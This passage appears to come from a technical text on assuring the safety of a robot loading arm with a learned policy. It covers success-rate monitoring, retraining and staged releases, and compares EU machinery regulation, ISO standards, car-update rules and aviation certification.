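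| True success rate | Chance of 90 or fewer successes | Chance of 85 or fewer successes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 55% | 7% |
| 85% | 94% | 54% |

An arm that is working as well as before has 90 or fewer successes in about 3 percent of windows. Running day and night at 120 cycles an hour, it completes almost 29 separate windows a day, enough to give a false warning on most days. Because the window moves forward one cycle at a time, the software makes many more checks than this, which makes false warnings even more likely. The rule also misses real changes. When the success rate has fallen to 90 percent, any given window has only a 55 percent chance of triggering the warning.

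A longer window reduces the noise. With 1,000 cycles and a true rate of 95 percent, the number of successes typically varies by about 7 from the expected 950, so a fall to 900 almost never happens by chance. But the arm takes more than eight hours to complete that many cycles. A sequential test, like those used earlier to compare two policies, can detect a large drop sooner while limiting false alarms.

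Neither change makes the success rate a good safety indicator. If a sharp edge rises too high once in 10,000 cycles, a window of 100 cycles has a 1 percent chance of containing such an event, and the cycle probably counts as a success anyway. The rule is better suited to helping maintenance staff detect worn gripper pads or a slippery new batch of parts. These problems can also affect safety, so a warning is a good reason to check the SPIs.

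### Retraining after release

A robot in service produces data that its developers lacked, including records of slips, jams and corrections by remote operators. Retraining on this data is often the quickest way to fix a problem, but it replaces the policy that the earlier tests measured. In ordinary software, engineers can trace which functions use a changed line of code. Retraining usually changes a large share of the weights at once, so a correction for oily parts can also alter how the arm moves dry ones.

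Suppose the loading arm succeeded 95 percent of the time with each of its eight parts. After retraining, it succeeds 99 percent of the time with seven of them but 83 percent with the eighth. The average has risen to 97 percent, so someone who looks only at the average will approve the update. But if the eighth part is the one with the sharp edge, the cell may have become more dangerous.

Service data are also biased. The safety controller stops the arm whenever someone comes too close, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of the arm moving near a person. Developers who favour fast, successful cycles may end up favouring those in which the arm took a shortcut past the worker's face. Corrections by remote operators reflect the operators' habits, including rushing at the end of a shift.

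Frequent updates limit what a service record can prove. Fifty arms running day and night collect about 36,000 hours in a month. If nobody is hurt, the upper bound on the injury rate is about one in 12,000 hours. A company that retrains such a fleet every month cannot show a lower rate for any single version, however many years the fleet has been running. It can combine the hours from several versions only if it can argue that they pose similar risks. Waymo's 271 million miles also span many software releases, so they support confidence in its release process more than in any one release.

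#### What to repeat for the loading arm

After retraining, engineers have to renew the evidence for the dropped part and the sharp edge, the two hazards without an adequate independent barrier. The evidence for the other branches remains valid as long as nobody has changed the scanner, the force limit, the clamp's interlock or how the policy connects to them. Even then, engineers need to check how often the protective stop is triggered, because the new policy may trigger it more often than the old one did.

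*Regression testing* means repeating earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something. For the arm, the test set should include every part, each past failure and the staged hazards, such as parts placed in the tray the wrong way round. Engineers should report the results for each part separately. They must also keep the test recordings out of the retraining data, which is easy to forget when both come from the same cell.

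A regression test is good at catching common problems but can miss rare ones. Suppose the old policy raised a sharp edge once in 10,000 cycles and the new one does so five times as often. A test of 200 ordinary rollouts of the new policy has a 90 percent chance of containing no such event. Starting the rollouts from positions that led to raised edges in the past would reveal more of these events, although a new policy can also raise an edge in ways the old one did not.

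The runtime monitor also needs a new threshold. The 59 successful rollouts used to set it take about half an hour to collect at full speed, but they should also cover different parts, lighting and times of day.

A *staged release* limits how many people an undetected problem can reach. It might proceed as follows:

1. Five cells with nobody inside run the new policy for 30,000 cycles in total, which takes just over two days. If no sharp edge rises too high, the 95 percent upper bound is one in 10,000 cycles.
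2. Workers return to those five cells, with all separate safety functions active. After 25 days the arms have run for 3,000 hours, enough to support the claim that the policy sends the arm towards a worker at most once in 1,000 hours, provided that it never does so.
3. The other cells receive the update in groups, and each group waits for the SPIs from the previous one.

This takes about a month, so a company that retrains monthly would start each new version just as it finished releasing the last. Retraining less often, or only for a stated reason, would give each version time to build up a record. The company should also keep the previous policy and its monitor threshold ready to reinstall together, because nobody has tested the old policy with the new threshold.

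Hardware changes call for similar care. New gripper pads, for example, change the friction on which the weight limits depend, even when the software stays the same. Kim and colleagues list "embodiment-aware revalidation" as a research direction in their survey of manipulation safety.

### Update rules for cars and aircraft

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for road vehicles in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certified *software update management system*, a documented process for preparing, checking and delivering updates. The certificate lasts at most three years.

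For each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles concerned, confirm that the new software works with their hardware, and assess whether it affects any system the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval before releasing it. An identification number links the software to the approval, so an inspector can check that a car has the correct version. If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. The manufacturer must also tell the user what the update changes.

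The United States does not apply this regulation. NHTSA is preparing new voluntary guidance, and Mondaq expects it to cover over-the-air updates. The agency can still use its recall powers when software is defective.

Aircraft makers use *configuration control*, which means keeping a record of every approved part and version and allowing changes only through a set procedure. Each piece of loadable software has a part number, which mechanics check after loading to confirm that the correct software was installed. Before changing the software, engineers analyse which requirements, code and tests the change affects. They classify the change as minor or major, and a major change to the aircraft's design needs approval before the aircraft flies with it. *DO-178C* also requires the maker to archive enough to rebuild the exact program years later.

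A robot maker could adopt most of the record-keeping directly. One release number for the loading arm should cover the policy's weights, the training data and code, the camera calibration, the low-level controller, and the monitor with its threshold. The maker must archive the weights, because retraining on the same data may not reproduce them exactly. An investigator could use this record to establish which policy was running when a worker got hurt.

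The impact analysis transfers less well to learned policies. Both industries expect engineers to work out what an update affects and retest those parts. For a retrained policy, the safe assumption is that the update affects every behaviour the policy controls. A manufacturer with an excellent process for delivering updates would still have to show that the new weights are safe, and neither industry's rules contain a test for that.

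Configuration control also fails if part of the policy runs on someone else's computers. An arm that calls a general-purpose model over the internet can start behaving differently when the supplier changes the model, even though every version number in the factory stays the same. The robot maker needs a fixed model version and notice before the supplier withdraws it. Otherwise, the factory may discover the update only when the SPIs change.

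## Who checks the safety argument

An aircraft maker must convince a public authority that a new type of airliner is safe before an airline can fly passengers in it. A company that builds a robot loading arm can usually decide for itself that the arm is safe, and an authority may not see the evidence until after an accident. Whether a carmaker must convince an authority beforehand depends on the country.

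### Robot maker, integrator and employer

Three parties usually share responsibility for an industrial robot:

| Party | What it has to show | In the loading cell |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm's own stops and limits work as stated. | Stopping distances for each speed and load |
| Integrator, who builds the arm into a working cell | The complete cell is safe for its intended use. | The scanner's position, the gripper's force, the clamp's interlock and the policy's movements |
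| Employer | People can work with the cell safely every day. | Training, inspections, orange gloves and no unlisted parts in the tray |

One company can have several of these roles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and treats anyone who builds a machine for their own use as its manufacturer. An arm that cannot yet perform a specific application is *partly completed machinery*. Its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration covering only the arm. The integrator who turns the arm into a loading cell becomes the cell's manufacturer and must assess the whole cell. If the factory's own engineers build the cell, the factory is the manufacturer.

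Employers have separate duties under workplace law. In the EU, they must assess the risks of the equipment they provide. In the United States, OSHA can inspect a workplace and fine the employer, but it does not approve robot designs before sale.

A fourth company often supplies the pretrained model for a robot with a learned policy. That company knows the most about the model's training, but the integrator has to declare the finished cell safe. The integrator therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to provide test results, disclose known failures and give notice of any new version.

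### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

*ISO 10218* is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the robot maker and covers the arm itself, including its stops, its speed and position limits, and the information supplied with it. Part 2 is for the integrator and covers the complete application, including the gripper, the parts, the layout and the people nearby. The integrator has to assess the risks, then check that the protective measures work in the finished cell.

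The 2025 edition includes much of *ISO/TS 15066*, the source of the separation formula used for the loading arm. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and is more specific about how reliable each safety function must be. It applies "collaborative" to an application instead of a robot, because an arm that is harmless with an empty gripper can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

Neither part contains specific requirements for control software that learned from data. The risk assessment in Part 2 still has to cover whatever movements the policy may make, and an integrator can do this by assuming that the policy could command any motion. This assumption works for the risk of the arm striking the worker. But the risk from the sharp part depends on how the policy grips it, and the standard gives no method for showing that the policy is good enough.

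*ISO 10218* is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A customer can ask an outside company to check conformity, but the standard itself does not require an independent assessment.

### Standards still in preparation

*ISO 25785-1* will cover industrial robots that balance actively, including two-legged ones. ISO is expected to publish it in mid-2028, well over a year after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until then, humanoid makers have to work out for themselves how to meet requirements written mainly for machines that stay upright without power.

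The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its motors once it has stopped, which would make a humanoid fall over. But it allows the power to stay on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state, and it requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks. A maker could base a safety argument on these provisions, but assessors have no published standard specific to balancing robots for judging whether that argument is sufficient.

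*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies uses of AI by their influence on safety functions. A network that triggers the arm's protective stop is part of a safety function. The loading arm's policy is outside the safety functions but can affect them indirectly, because it determines how often the arm needs a protective stop. If retraining doubles how often the policy sends the arm towards the worker, the expected rate of strikes doubles, even though the stop has not changed.

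The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for class III. A VLA used as a safety function would probably belong in class III.

*TR 5469* is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, a technical specification still in draft, is meant to provide requirements, along with guidance and worked examples. A maker can use the draft to prepare, but cannot claim conformity until the specification is published.

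### How the EU Machinery Regulation works

The Machinery Regulation lets most manufacturers assess their own machines. It requires an outside check only for certain products listed in its Annex I:

| Product | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Listed in Part A, such as vehicle lifts and some machine-learned safety functions | A notified body, in every case |
| Listed in Part B, such as devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
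| Not listed | The manufacturer |

A *notified body* is a testing or certification organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products. It can examine a sample of the product's design, approve and audit the manufacturer's quality system, or check a single machine, which would suit a one-off robot cell. If the product does not meet the requirements, the notified body has to refuse the certificate. It is independent of the design team, but the manufacturer pays it for the assessment.

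Annex I lists neither robot arms nor metal-cutting machines like the one in the example. The integrator can therefore do its own assessment of the loading cell, sign the declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. The scanner and the safety controller are listed in Part B, so their makers may already have had them checked. The integrator still has to check that the scanner is mounted low enough for a kneeling worker.

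The cell must meet the same safety requirements even when the manufacturer assesses it itself. The European Union requires every manufacturer to carry out a risk assessment that includes misuse resulting from "readily predictable human behaviour". Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a piece held by the machine must not fall or be ejected, so the loading arm must not drop a 2 kg part while braking. The manufacturer also has to remove hazards or install protection before relying on warnings and training, so smoothing the edges of the parts takes priority over telling the worker to keep their face away. If current technology cannot meet an objective, the machine has to come as close to it as possible.

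The manufacturer must keep technical documentation for at least ten years. It can organise the documentation as a safety case, but the regulation does not require this. Authorities can request the source code if they need it to check conformity. This power would help less with a learned policy, because the regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, and humans cannot understand a file of numerical weights.

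After a machine is sold, national *market surveillance authorities* can investigate it if they believe it is dangerous. They can demand corrections, restrict sales and have the product recalled. They can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. However, they need a reason to investigate, which for a robot cell may be an injury.

### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

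Part A of Annex I includes safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body then has to assess only the learned safety system. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most robot developers train a network and then fix its weights before release, so the reach of Part A depends heavily on whether such a *frozen* model counts as self-evolving.

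In *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), the testing company Intertek argues that a pretrained network's behaviour counts as evolving because it evolved during training. The product also still responds to new situations in ways that no engineer wrote down. On this reading, a pretrained network that detects anomalies would need an outside assessment even if its weights never change again. Intertek cites no authority for this reading, and it sells certification, so a broad reading would bring it more business.

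The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, partly support both readings. The European Union gives data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for listing these systems. The first two also apply to a frozen network, which favours the broad reading. Another recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, which favours the narrow reading. But nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense, so supporters of the broad reading can argue that it meets only one of the exemption's two conditions.

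The narrow reading fits the rest of the text better. The text requires manufacturers to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, and mentions changes that the machine makes in its learning phase. Both phrases describe a product that changes after sale better than one whose weights are fixed. Under the narrow reading, though, two networks with identical weights at sale could face different checks because only one can continue learning.

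The dispute affects some designs more than others. In this table, all the networks are frozen:

| Design | If frozen models count | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that loads parts and performs no safety function | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| A separately sold camera that detects people and stops the arm | Notified body | Notified body, unless suitable harmonised standards cover it |
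| A network built into the cell that recognises a raised edge and stops the arm | Notified body, for that network's safety system | Manufacturer |

The camera is in Part B in any case, because it detects people. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, notes in its explainer *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that harmonised machinery standards addressing AI are not yet available. The camera's maker may therefore need a notified body under either reading. The answer matters most for the raised-edge detector.

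An official guide could reduce the uncertainty. *MEG meeting minutes* (2025) record a preparatory meeting to set up an editorial group that will draft a guide to the regulation. The guide would influence manufacturers and notified bodies, but only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation. In the meantime, a manufacturer with a frozen safety network could ask a notified body to assess it voluntarily, which costs less than finding out after sale that an assessment was compulsory.

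### A learned policy with no safety function

The loading arm's policy loads parts, and separate equipment stops the arm. On the plain wording of Annex I, the policy therefore falls outside Part A, whether or not "self-evolving" includes frozen models. The integrator would normally assess the cell without a notified body, even though two of the cell's five hazards depend on the policy.

The EU's AI Act would have imposed requirements on high-risk AI in machinery on top of those in the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) changed this by moving the AI requirements into machinery law. The European Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation through further legal acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These acts will reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. Until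 machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show conformity.

The amendment also changes the definition of a "safety component". AI used solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance does not count if those purposes are unrelated to safety, but AI does count if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The loading arm's policy automates a job, but it can also swing a sharp part past someone's face, so there is a good case that it is a safety component.

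This is still not enough to make the policy high-risk. The product must also already belong to a group subject to third-party assessment, according to a UK government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). Products outside Annex I do not meet this condition. According to the memorandum, relatively few machines are likely to qualify as high-risk at present. The new AI requirements would therefore probably not apply to the loading arm, although the general safety requirements still would.

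The boundary can move if the safety case relies on the policy. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. If the safety case claims that the worker's face is protected *because* the policy always holds the long end down, an assessor could argue that the policy performs a safety function, which might bring it into Part A. A manufacturer that describes the same policy as plain automation could avoid the question. The rules give manufacturers a reason to be vague about this reliance on the policy, which a safety case should state openly.

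The Commission could close this gap by adding a category to Annex I, if it finds that the category presents a serious potential risk. The category would go into Part A if at least one further condition holds, such as missing standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. Otherwise it would go into Part B, where manufacturers that follow suitable harmonised standards can still assess their own machines. Learned manipulation could plausibly meet one of the conditions for Part A, but evidence of serious risk is harder to find, because the Commission relies on accident data from member states, and accident reports rarely identify the policy that controlled a robot.

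The amended AI Act also requires suppliers of AI models to give makers of high-risk systems the information and access they need. The Commission has been told to carry some of the Act's duties over to machinery, but not this one. A robot integrator will therefore still depend largely on its contract with the model supplier for these.

### Logs and retraining

The European Union requires two kinds of log that bear on learned systems. Machines must make it possible to keep a record of interventions and of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the manufacturer keeps this data for one year. Both logs are for showing conformity if an authority asks with good reason, and neither is a regular report on injuries or near misses.

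The separate controller that stops the loading arm is safety software, so its versions belong in the five-year log. It is less clear whether the policy's versions do. The machine must collect evidence of any change to its installed software, and new policy weights should count as such a change, but this requirement does not specify how long to keep the evidence. The integrator would be wise to keep it for five years too.

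Retraining can also lead to a new conformity assessment. This happens if it is a *substantial modification*, which has to pass several tests:

1. Someone changes the machine after it is sold or put into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs either protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

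Suppose the factory retrains the policy on its own initiative, and sharp edges now rise five times as often. If the cell needs a new light beam connected to the safety controller, the change meets all four tests, so the factory takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new assessment. If smoothing the parts is enough to solve the problem, the change may fail the fourth test, even though the risk increased by the same amount.

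A manufacturer that plans to retrain every month can avoid the second test by describing the updates in advance. Its original risk assessment then has to cover updates that do not exist yet. One way to do this is to specify the limits every new policy has to meet, the tests it has to pass, and the safety functions no update may change. An update outside those limits would no longer count as planned.

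### How countries approve automated cars

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules on driverless vehicles that are built around a safety case. The manufacturer must also show that it has a working *safety management system*, the procedures by which it finds and controls risks. Assessors audit those procedures, examine the safety case and run tests on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must then monitor the vehicles in service and report to the authorities.

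The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Under the UN's 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU countries, the UK and Japan, a national authority approves a type of vehicle, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The United States belongs to a 1998 agreement, under which each country writes the rules into its own law and keeps its own method of certification. A UN regulation normally takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so the first approvals under the new regulation are unlikely before 2027.

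The EU already has its own scheme, *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. An approval authority checks the manufacturer's safety management and its evidence for the driving system, usually with help from a designated testing organisation called a technical service. The 2022 version covered vehicles made in small series. Approving a vehicle does not determine where it may operate, because member states still control access to their roads.

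Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation, and the government must name a company responsible for how it drives. A service with no one in charge inside the vehicle also needs a licensed operator. Self-driving vehicles must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, with earlier pilots under a separate permit system.

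In the United States, manufacturers certify that each of their vehicles meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale. The standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but include no test of how well software drives. A car with a steering wheel and the usual equipment can therefore comply regardless of how its driving system performs. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls once the car is on the road.

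Some states also require their own permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The department said that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. Cruise denied withholding the video of the dragging. The department could act quickly once it had decided to suspend the permits, but that decision depended on finding out what the car had done.

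Approving a type of car is easier than approving a type of robot cell. Cars of one type leave the factory nearly identical, so one assessment can cover thousands of them. Integrators can build many different cells around the same arm, each with its own gripper, parts and people. An authority could approve the arm and its safety controller as a type, but someone would still have to check each installation.

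### Certification in aviation

An airliner's manufacturer starts talking to the aviation authority early in the design. The two agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets them. If the design includes something the rules did not anticipate, the authority can set special conditions. The manufacturer then supplies analyses and test results, including those from flight tests. The authority grants a *type certificate* only when it accepts this evidence, and each individual aircraft also needs a certificate of airworthiness.

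Authorities can still require inspections or modifications after aircraft enter service, and they can ground a whole type.

Aviation authorities delegate some of the checking to industry. The FAA lets approved employees of aircraft makers do part of it on the agency's behalf, and EASA relies on design organisations whose procedures it has approved. The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of this arrangement. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and its own staff did not fully understand a flight-control function that could repeatedly push the nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and authorities around the world grounded the type. Delegated reviewers know the design well, but they need to be able to report problems without risking their careers.

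EASA is writing rules for machine learning through a separate process. *NPA 2025-07*, a notice of proposed amendment from November 2025, builds on the learning-assurance guidance described earlier. It proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of meeting them. A planned second proposal would fit these specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Until EASA completes this work, applicants must agree their approach with the agency case by case.

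The 2026 EU amendment also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Aviation therefore keeps its own authority and certification process, as machinery keeps its system of manufacturers and notified bodies.

### The three sectors compared

The robot column describes an ordinary industrial cell in the EU from January 2027.

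| | Robots | Cars | Airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company submits | Usually nothing before use. It keeps a risk assessment and technical documentation, which authorities can request. | A safety case, evidence about its safety management and test results under the new UN rules. In the United States, it certifies its own vehicles. | Analyses, test results and other evidence that it agreed with the authority beforehand |
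| Who reviews it before use | The manufacturer, or a notified body for some products in Annex I | An approval authority in the EU, or the government in the UK. The United States has no federal approval, but some states require permits. | EASA, the FAA or another national authority, with some work delegated to approved companies or staff |
| Are in-service reports compulsory? | Not routinely. The manufacturer must tell authorities if it believes a machine breaks the rules and presents a risk. Workplace accidents have separate reporting rules. | Yes, under the new UN rules and the American crash-reporting order | Yes, for listed safety events |
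| Who can withdraw permission | Market surveillance authorities can have a product withdrawn or recalled. Notified bodies can withdraw their own certificates. | The approval authority, or the UK government for its authorisations. In the United States, NHTSA can order recalls and states can suspend permits. | The aviation authority, which can suspend certificates and ground aircraft |
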